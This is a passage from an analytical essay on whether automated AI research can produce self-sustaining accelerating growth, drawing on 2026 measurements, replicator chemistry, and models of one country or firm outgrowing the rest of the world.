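These estimates describe a future in which AI does most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong the feedback loop is now by tracing the effects of a single software improvement. Better software raises AI capability, which raises research effort, which brings further software improvements. The acceleration sustains itself if the resulting improvement is larger than the original one.

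Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. When the returns are 1, cumulative research must double to double efficiency again, so those 4.5 points have to double research effort. They calculate that each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%.

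Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI clearly helped engineers. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, while 15% a point would have produced a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

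That conclusion seems reasonable but not very secure. They consider the fourfold figure a likely overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be 2% to 4% a point. But they also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all stages of development. At that rate, if research input only tripled, the returns would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% they estimate. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which the average since early 2025 would not show. If the entire fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each added 19%.

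A second method uses the share of a laboratory's budget spent on running AI systems to estimate how much those systems contribute at the margin. This assumes that the laboratory divides its money sensibly between people, experiments and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that one ECI point is worth the same as having 15% to 30% more copies of the same system. At 30%, the loop would sustain itself only if a laboratory spent more than half of its research budget on running AI researchers, and at 15% even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

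Nobody outside the laboratories knows that share, but it is rising fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Automated researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly contribute to a released product. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, which he describes as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

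How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments. The table assumes that the two initially contribute equally to progress, that λ = 1, and that computing power for experiments stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
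| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and other inputs is below 1, even infinitely many automated researchers can speed up progress only by a limited amount. After that, progress depends on whatever feedback remains without them. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can eventually become the main driver of progress.

In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research staff and computing power from how laboratories' choices responded to the relative prices of the two. Their estimates ranged from almost no substitution to easy substitution. Much depends on whether an experiment must be nearly as large as the models it is meant to improve. If so, each experiment needs more computing power as models grow, and a laboratory's additional chips allow fewer extra experiments than their number suggests.

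One reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ones and stop bad ones earlier. Software improvements also reduce the computation each experiment needs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, compares a more efficient algorithm to a larger stock of hardware. If the efficiency of experiments rises with W, an input that seems fixed grows within the feedback loop.

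Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this reply. If most improvements help only in large models, they cannot fully replace the chips needed to train such models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Let T be training computing power, and let capability be T times the smaller of W and T, where better software raises W. With T = 100, improving the software raises capability until W reaches 100 and capability reaches 10,000. After that, better software does not raise capability until the laboratory buys more chips.

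But researchers may have found these particular improvements because their employers kept buying chips. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have had more reason to look for methods that work at small scale. The historical record can't show how many such methods exist.

A randomised experiment could help measure how labour and computing power affect research progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams different amounts of each or, more cheaply, varying AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

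So much labour may also be hard to use. The usual equation assumes that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, 2^λ, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this extrapolation implausible, because additional researchers help only if they can divide the work usefully and combine the results. If there were a fixed limit on how much extra researchers could speed up progress, increasing R would eventually have no effect and the feedback exponent would fall back to φ. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce an explosion, so the limit presumably is far off or rises with technology.

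### Ceilings and development cycles

Some kinds of software have very little room to improve. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed, optimisation can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a system with two necessary processes, of which AI can improve only one. If each takes half the computing time and AI makes one of them a hundred times faster, the total time falls only to 50.5% of the original. Efficiency rises sharply for a while, then stalls until the other process improves. They call this a growth spurt and consider such spurts likely, because AI helps most with work that is easy to check.

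Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats such limits as a frontier that research approaches. He divides the feedback from AI to research by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls this ratio, λη/β in the notation used here, a reproduction number, like the one for epidemics. Near the frontier, β grows without bound, so the ratio falls below 1 and acceleration stops. In one of his reference settings, a feedback strength of 4 would sustain acceleration only until capability was halfway to the frontier. The frontier limits each method rather than progress as a whole, because a new kind of AI system could open up a more distant one.

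Burtsev also includes the time a laboratory needs to train, test and deploy a new system. If this development cycle has length τ, research today uses the software of one cycle ago:

dW/dt = k × W(t−τ)^(λη) × W(t)^(1−β)

The condition λη > β still separates acceleration from slowdown. But with a positive β, W can no longer become infinite at a finite date, because the software of one cycle ago was finite and can support only a finite amount of research now. Instead, by his result for very fast research, each cycle multiplies a gain in ln W by about λη/β. The logarithm of W then grows exponentially, so W grows double-exponentially.

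A fixed delay therefore turns a finite-time blow-up into Kurzweil's growth law, without an exponentially growing budget. With λη/β = 1.2 and a six-month cycle, ln W doubles at most once every 1.9 years, however quickly the automated researchers work. The blow-up could return if automation also kept shortening the cycle, but some steps, such as long training runs, would be hard to shorten without more chips.

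Physical limits also constrain improvement. Jafari and colleagues translate a data centre's power supply, cooling, memory and bandwidth into an upper bound on its rate of improvement. If the bound stays fixed, capability on their scale rises at most linearly. But a power cap alone limits only how much a facility can compute, and a more efficient algorithm can achieve more with the same amount of computation.

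### Loops through hardware and money

So far we have assumed a constant number of chips, which makes an explosion harder. In practice, better AI can also help design chips and pay for more of them.

Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain accelerating growth can sustain it together. Suppose that doubling knowledge in either software or hardware multiplies the rate of new ideas by 2^0.6 in the same field and by 2^0.5 in the other. Each field alone has a feedback exponent of 0.6, so its growth would slow down. But if knowledge in both fields doubles, new ideas in both arrive 2^1.1 times as fast, and growth accelerates. Burtsev applies the same mathematics to laboratories that learn from one another, where the whole industry can pass the threshold for accelerating growth even if no single laboratory does.

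Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a general model of such networks. They include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, and find that growth becomes explosive if all the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of other research leads the model economy to a singularity within six years. The paper reports that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough, which Tadepalli's second condition also requires.

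Cunningham and colleagues give a version of this condition for a single AI company but leave estimating it to later work, though a rough guess is possible from their figures. At 9% a point, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, where 1 would be self-sustaining. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year, so each point came with about 8% more revenue. If better models caused all of this growth and the stock of training chips kept pace with revenue, the loop through money would add about 0.5, bringing the total to slightly above 1.

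This is generous, because revenue also grows as more people use existing models. Laboratories also get most of their money from investors, whose willingness to pay may change faster than models improve. An economy growing by a few percent a year can't supply threefold increases for long. Still, the calculation suggests that Cunningham and colleagues' "not yet" applies mainly to software on its own.

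### Measurements from 2026

The most direct figures on automated research come from AI laboratories. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic sorted the company's model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

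The increase is remarkable, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it published totals without the task list or individual ratings. An AI that leads a task under supervision also hasn't fully automated it. Even if AI did that 26% of tasks for free, research input would be at most about 2.2 times as large at σ = 0.61, and 1.35 times at σ = 0, according to the formula for the human bottleneck.

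Other company figures measure research progress less directly. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't show they made eight times as many discoveries. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than the human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. Choosing experiments well could matter a great deal if computing power is the bottleneck, but this too is the company's own test.

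People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. A METR study of experienced open-source developers in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed them down. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer randomised trials and regular figures on how laboratories divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI.

Outside evaluators measure what AI systems can do, so their records can show whether growth is speeding up. In METR's Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, every 131 days from 2023 on and every 89 days from 2024 on. That looks like faster-than-exponential growth, although the last figure covers a short period and METR later revised some recent values down by up to 20%. By May the best systems had horizons of about 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer ones.

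The horizon is also an awkward scale for detecting a blow-up. Toby Ord proposes that an AI system fails at a constant rate for each hour a task would take a human. The 50% horizon would then be 0.69 divided by the failure rate, so a system that stopped making mistakes would have an infinite horizon without being infinitely capable. A falling doubling time could just mean that the failure rate was approaching zero.

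By contrast, the pace of improvement on the ECI seems to have increased once and then stayed roughly constant, as in the changes of regime in the history of computing. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at about 15 points a year. Its September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

Because the index rises with the logarithm of computing power, a steady gain of 14 points a year corresponds to exponential growth. At 6.5 points for each factor of e, effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows eight- to ninefold a year. Genewein and colleagues get a similar figure, about tenfold, by multiplying improvements in hardware (1.5-fold), investment (2.5-fold) and algorithms (threefold). Software accounts for slightly less than half of that growth in logarithmic terms. If laboratories stopped adding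 chips, progress would therefore slow by more than half before any software loop could speed it up again.

Steady growth in the ECI doesn't show that the loop is weak because, as Burtsev points out, a system just above the threshold initially looks almost the same as one just below it. Accelerating growth could also reflect rising inputs alone, as in the history of computing, since research staff and chips have both been growing by a factor of two or three a year. Testing for feedback requires measuring how much each generation of AI increased the research that produced the next, after allowing for additional people and chips.

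Forecasters mostly expected moderate acceleration at best. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. That could happen without the growth rate tripling if λη turned out to be smaller than β.

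## Competition between growing rivals: parabolic, exponential and hyperbolic replicators

The growth laws so far describe one stock growing on its own. When several rivals grow together, the feedback exponent also affects whether the small ones survive. Biologists and chemists worked out the theory for replicators, molecules that copy themselves, while trying to explain how life began. Some writers on AI now apply similar reasoning to countries and companies.

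### One equation, three outcomes

Let x_i be the amount of replicator type i. Each type follows the feedback equation at its own copying speed, k_i:

dx_i/dt = k_i x_i^a

To make the types compete, suppose that an outflow removes all of them at the same percentage rate, D, which adjusts so that the total always equals 1. Then x_i is the share of type i, and it grows at the percentage rate k_i x_i^(a−1) − D. Subtracting one type's rate from another's eliminates D:

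growth rate of x₁/x₂ = k₁x₁^(a−1) − k₂x₂^(a−1)

With a = 1/2, each type copies itself at the rate k_i/√x_i, so a type grows faster when it is rare. The shares stop changing only when these rates are equal, which happens when each share is proportional to k_i². Varga and Szathmáry proved in 1997 that this equilibrium is unique and that all competing types survive. With two types, one whose k is a tenth of its rival's keeps about 1% of the total.

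With a = 1, the ratio grows at the constant rate k₁ − k₂. The type with the largest k takes over, however rare it was at the start.

With a = 2, the ratio grows at the rate k₁x₁ − k₂x₂. The type with the largest k_i x_i gains on all the others, which increases its advantage further, so it wins. The shares would stay constant if k₁x₁ = k₂x₂, but even a slight disturbance to that balance would let one type pull ahead and win.

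For example, suppose a slow copier with k = 1 starts with 80% of the total, and a fast copier with k = 2 has the other 20%. The table shows the slow copier's share.

| Time | a = 1/2 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 87% |
| 2 | 26% | 35% | 93% |
| 5 | 20% | 2.6% | 99.5% |
| Long run | 20% | 0% | 100% |

When a = 2, the slow copier wins because its k_i x_i is 0.8 and the fast copier's is 0.4. The fast copier would have needed more than a third of the total to win. A newcomer that starts as one molecule in a million would have to copy itself about a million times faster than the established type to win, so a rare improvement has practically no chance.

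Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, give the usual names for these outcomes: "survival of everybody" for a below 1, "survival of the fittest" for a = 1 and "survival of the common" for a above 1. They also show that a parabolic population with a fixed total goes through the same sequence of shares as one that grows freely, but with different timing. The same algebra works for a = 2. If the two types in the example grow freely, the slow copier's population becomes infinite at time 1.25, when the fast one's has only doubled.

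### Why short templates grow parabolically

In 1986 the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski reported a short DNA strand that could copy itself without enzymes. The strand acts as a template and holds two shorter fragments side by side until they join into a new strand. He found that the rate of copying rose with the square root of the amount of template, so four times as many strands made copies only twice as fast. Strazewski (2019) recalls in *The Beginning of Systems Chemistry* that Reza Ghadiri and colleagues found the same law ten years later in peptides, which are short chains of amino acids.

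The square root arises because a template and its copy tend to stick together, and a paired strand cannot serve as a template. Let A be the concentration of single strands and B that of pairs. Single strands pair at a rate proportional to A², and pairs separate at a rate proportional to B. If both processes are fast compared with copying, they nearly balance, so B is proportional to A². When most strands are paired, the total strand concentration is about 2B, so A rises only as the square root of the total. Since only single strands are copied, the total's growth rate is also proportional to its square root, which gives an exponent of 1/2. Other self-copying molecules have given different exponents below 1, but *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts* (2023) describes values near 1/2 as the most common.

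Eörs Szathmáry and Irina Gladkih showed in 1989 that competing parabolic replicators can coexist. In *From Replicators to Reproducers* (1997), Szathmáry and Maynard Smith argued that this coexistence mattered for early life. Inaccurate copying kept the first replicators short, so no single molecule could carry much information, but a population of different molecules could carry more.

Survival of everybody also limits natural selection, because a better copier can't displace a worse one. Strazewski describes one way around this, in which the molecules live in separate compartments that grow and divide. Compartments with a better mixture of molecules can then outcompete the rest, even though the molecules inside them continue to coexist.

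### The hypercycle

In the 1970s Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed a different way to keep several short replicators together. In their hypercycle, each type helps copy the next, and the last helps copy the first. Copying therefore requires a template to meet a helper. If both become twice as common, they meet four times as often, so the cycle grows with an exponent of 2.

The members of one hypercycle support each other, but rival hypercycles compete under a = 2. If every member of a new hypercycle is a thousand times rarer than its counterpart in the established one, each template meets its helper a thousand times less often. The new cycle's percentage growth rate is then a thousandth of the established cycle's, unless its chemistry is much better. The review *Hypercycle* calls this "one-for-ever selection" and uses it to explain why all life shares one genetic code and builds its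 molecules with the same handedness. Almost any code might have worked, but the first to become common could prevent later ones from spreading.

*Hypercycle* attributes this robustness to exponential growth, but that can't be the full explanation, because with a = 1 a more efficient newcomer would win from any starting share. The advantage of being common comes from dependence on a partner, which raises the exponent above 1.

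The hypercycle was meant to let different replicators coexist, but it may not do so. A molecule that accepts help without helping the next member can spread and break the cycle. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, a review of early replicator models, argues that the hypercycle may fail to maintain coexistence for several reasons, then turns to parabolic growth as a simpler alternative.

### Does parabolic growth still select?

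In 1999 Lifson and Lifson objected that coexistence disappears once the model includes the decay of molecules. Scheuring and Szathmáry replied in 2001 that this depends on which molecules decay. The journal printed a further response, *Coexistence and Darwinian selection among replicators* (2001), directly after their paper.

*Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* (Meszéna and Szathmáry, 2001) explains the disagreement by counting how many copies a strand makes in its lifetime. If only single strands decay, a strand is safe while paired. Pairing then delays its copying but doesn't reduce the number of copies it eventually makes, so common types have no lasting disadvantage and the best copier wins. If pairs decay too, strands of a common type spend more of their lives paired, when they can't copy. A rarer type can then survive even if it copies more slowly.

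Let d be the decay rate of single strands and δ that of pairs (here δ is not the constant in the idea production function). If all types decay alike, a rare type with copying speed k₂ can invade an established type with speed k₁ when

k₂ > k₁/(1 + 2δB/(dA))

Suppose pairs decay at a tenth of the rate of single strands, but there are five pairs for every single strand. The denominator is then 2, so a rival can invade if it is just over half as fast as the established type. If δ = 0, the rival must be faster than the established type. The outflow in the fixed-total model removes pairs and single strands at the same rate, which is like setting δ = d.

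Coexistence also requires each type to pair mainly with its own kind. If all types pair with one another equally well, each grows at the percentage rate k_i/√X, where X is their combined amount. Crowding then slows every type by the same factor, and the type with the largest k wins. The total still grows parabolically if the k values are similar, so parabolic growth alone doesn't show that every type will survive.

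The simple equation also wrongly implies that no type can go extinct, because a type's growth rate, k_i/√x_i, rises without limit as the type becomes rare. In reality, the strands of a very rare type hardly ever meet one another, so the type grows exponentially at a finite rate and dies out if the outflow is faster. To address this, Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, modelled single and paired strands separately and found definite limits on how many types can coexist. Raising the total concentration increased the number of surviving types, but supplying more raw material without raising the total usually reduced that number, because faster copying weakens the differences in pairing between rare and common types.

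Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024), in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, included chance in their simulations of ten types of short RNA-like strands in populations of a fixed size. They counted a type as surviving if it still made up at least a thousandth of the population. On average, 87% of types survived with 100,000 molecules and a 2.8-fold difference in speed between the slowest and fastest types, but only 26% survived with 1,000 molecules and a 19-fold difference.

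The k² rule predicts part of this loss. With a 19-fold range of speeds, the slowest of the ten types should have a share of 1/1,330, which is less than one molecule in a population of 1,000. Strands rich in G and C were also more likely to disappear. In the model, these two RNA letters bind twice as strongly as the other two, so strands rich in them spend more time paired. When Paczkó and colleagues gave all types the same share of G and C and stopped different types from pairing, all ten survived in a population of 10,000.

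Paczkó and colleagues also examined copying errors. Under exponential growth, a type that copies itself A times as fast as its mutants disappears if fewer than 1/A of its copies are correct. They found no such error threshold for parabolic growth in an infinite population, as long as some copies are correct. This result depends on the assumption that the growth rate of rare types has no upper limit, which Kovács and colleagues reject. In a review published with *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, a referee similarly objected that the inhibition may be negligible at low concentrations. In the simulations of finite populations, raising the error rate from 1% to 15% per letter reduced the share of surviving types from 65% to 16%.

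Scarcity can also restore selection. In a version of the model where raw material flows in, Paczkó and colleagues found that reducing the inflow shrank the population and could leave a single type. Kovács and colleagues kept the total fixed when they varied the supply of raw material, so the two findings are compatible.

Chemists have also achieved exponential copying without enzymes. In a 1998 experiment, von Kiedrowski's group attached template strands to a solid surface. Fragments joined on each template, and the researchers then released the copies and attached them elsewhere on the surface, where they became templates. Separating the strands removed the inhibition that causes parabolic growth.

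An exponential type can reduce a parabolic type to a small share of the total without eliminating it. Suppose a parabolic type with speed k₁ shares a container with an exponential type with speed k₂. In the simple equation, their per-capita growth rates are equal when the parabolic type's amount is (k₁/k₂)². This amount doesn't depend on the total, so any further increase in the total goes to the exponential type. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, the parabolic type makes up a quarter of a total of 1 but only 0.25% of a total of 100. Kovács and colleagues found the same pattern in their fuller model, where random fluctuations could then eliminate the parabolic types.

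### Rivals that grow by knowledge

Firms and countries don't have to share a fixed total, since all of them can grow. Let W₁ and W₂ be the knowledge of two rivals that have the same k and learn nothing from each other. Then

growth rate of W₁/W₂ = k(W₁^(a−1) − W₂^(a−1))

The leader's relative advantage shrinks if a is below 1, stays constant if a equals 1 and widens if a is above 1. Even when a is above 1, a laggard may still become richer every year, unlike the losing replicator.

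A lead also widens under the double exponential that Kurzweil derived from networks. The logarithm of W₁/W₂ grows exponentially, so by the time growth rates have risen tenfold, a 10% lead has become a 2.6-fold lead. Kurzweil also derived a double exponential from growing spending. In that case, two rivals with equal budgets always grow at the same rate, so their ratio never changes. Faster-than-exponential growth therefore widens a lead only if each rival's growth rate depends on its own stock.

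Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the a = 2 argument to national economies. It assumes that AI and robots can do all human work, so a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. If that makes growth faster than exponential, the largest economy could eventually produce more than 99% of world output. It would then have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a large enough lead to dominate the world, without attacking anyone. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much, and the evidence on software research doesn't settle whether a will exceed 1.

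Even if a exceeds 1, a small lead takes a long time to become total. The table shows how much the leader of two isolated rivals with equal k must grow before it has 99% of their combined stock. The exponent 1.55 is Roodman's estimate from the history of world output.

| Exponent a | Leader starts with 51% | Leader starts with 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,400-fold | 74-fold |
| 1.55 | 86,000-fold | 220-fold |
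| 1.1 | 4 × 10²¹-fold | 160 million-fold |
| 1 | never | never |

With a = 2, a country that starts with 70% of world output could plausibly dominate after about six doublings. It would probably reach physical limits before dominating if a were 1.1. Whether faster-than-exponential growth leads to a winner-takes-all outcome therefore depends on how far the exponent is above 1 and how much growth remains possible.

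Trade changes which rivals we should compare. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and the rest of the world formed a single bloc, the bloc would have the advantage. With a = 2 and equal k, the bloc's output would reach infinity when US output had grown by only half. Forethought concludes that a country or alliance needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. It considers this possible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. It estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but if US output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be 73%. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

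No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output. Advanced chips, for example, depend on suppliers in many countries. Forethought considers a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader's share would be unchanged, but under a = 2 all later growth would take three times as long. The leader might avoid most of this loss by separating gradually, or by using the threat of separation to get better terms of trade.

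### When knowledge spreads

The equations for isolated rivals assume that each rival uses only the knowledge it produced. If everyone can use all knowledge instead, each rival's proportional growth rate is k_i times the combined total. Total knowledge still grows hyperbolically if the k_i are equal, but the ratio W₁/W₂ now grows at a proportional rate of (k₁ − k₂) times the total. Rivals with equal k keep their shares, and a small newcomer with a higher k can overtake the leader. As with molecules that stick to one another, the outcome depends on whether each rival's growth rate depends on its own stock or the combined one.

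In practice, copying takes time. Suppose both rivals do research with a = 2, and the laggard also copies a fraction c of the gap each year:

dW₂/dt = kW₂² + c(W₁ − W₂)

The gap, measured as a share of the leader's knowledge, then changes at the rate kW₂ − c, where kW₂ is how fast the laggard would grow from its own research alone. If kW₂ is 3% a year and c is 10%, the gap shrinks by about 7% a year. If c stays at 10%, the gap starts to widen again once the laggard's own research adds more than 10% a year. Copying therefore has to speed up as growth accelerates to keep the rivals together.

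Historical evidence on the speed of copying is mixed. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. But *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Available knowledge may not help a country that lacks the capital, skills or institutions to use it.

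Forethought considers the spread of technology the most serious objection to its argument. AI methods have been hard to keep secret. According to the essay, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques, and OpenAI made similar systems easier to build just by announcing its o1 model. Selling access to an AI also lets others train their own models on its answers.

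Trade would spread physical technology too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn more by selling their services abroad. In Forethought's example, American AI directs German workers as they use existing German machines to build better robots. The robots, and the factories that make the next generation, would be in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, German firms might also keep most of the profit.

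A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to become much harder once AI systems do all the sensitive research, because no human employee would know enough to leak it and no human spy could join the research team. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest if it had a lead of months or years in automating AI research and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

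This argument is stronger for software than for the whole economy. Secrecy could protect research inside a data centre, but customers can take apart a robot or a chip. Laggards could also catch up in AI before the leader has outgrown them industrially, if improvements in AI level off while countries are still building factories and robots. The commenter's case therefore depends on the leader turning its software lead into physical production very quickly.

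A leader could also try to slow copying. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes government action to keep the United States in the lead. Its title comes from Kenneth Pomeranz's book about how Europe pulled ahead of China. But staying ahead is a much weaker aim than outgrowing everyone else. A country that mainly wants higher income would allow many of the sales that help its rivals catch up. To increase its share of world output instead, a government would have to block profitable exports and keep its companies from competing for foreign customers.

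Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power might do this, or that an alliance of democracies might do it to authoritarian countries by extending existing export controls on AI chips. But members of an alliance could then do the same to each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Some might refuse to join because they foresee this. A shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them, and within a single country, the government could prevent a split.

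A company could keep its knowledge to itself more easily, but it would start much smaller. Forethought considers a company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. The company's capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest in nine months. With the one-year doubling time that Forethought originally expected, catching up would take almost nine years even if the rest of the world did not grow. In a later note, Forethought considers faster doubling more plausible if AI first improves well beyond human ability, but governments would also have to leave the company alone throughout.

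If technology has limits, a country that leads in knowledge will eventually stop improving and the others will catch up. Forethought argues that the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming physical resources while it is ahead, particularly in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Unlike knowledge, that energy is nearly fixed in total, so one country's use of it leaves less for the others.
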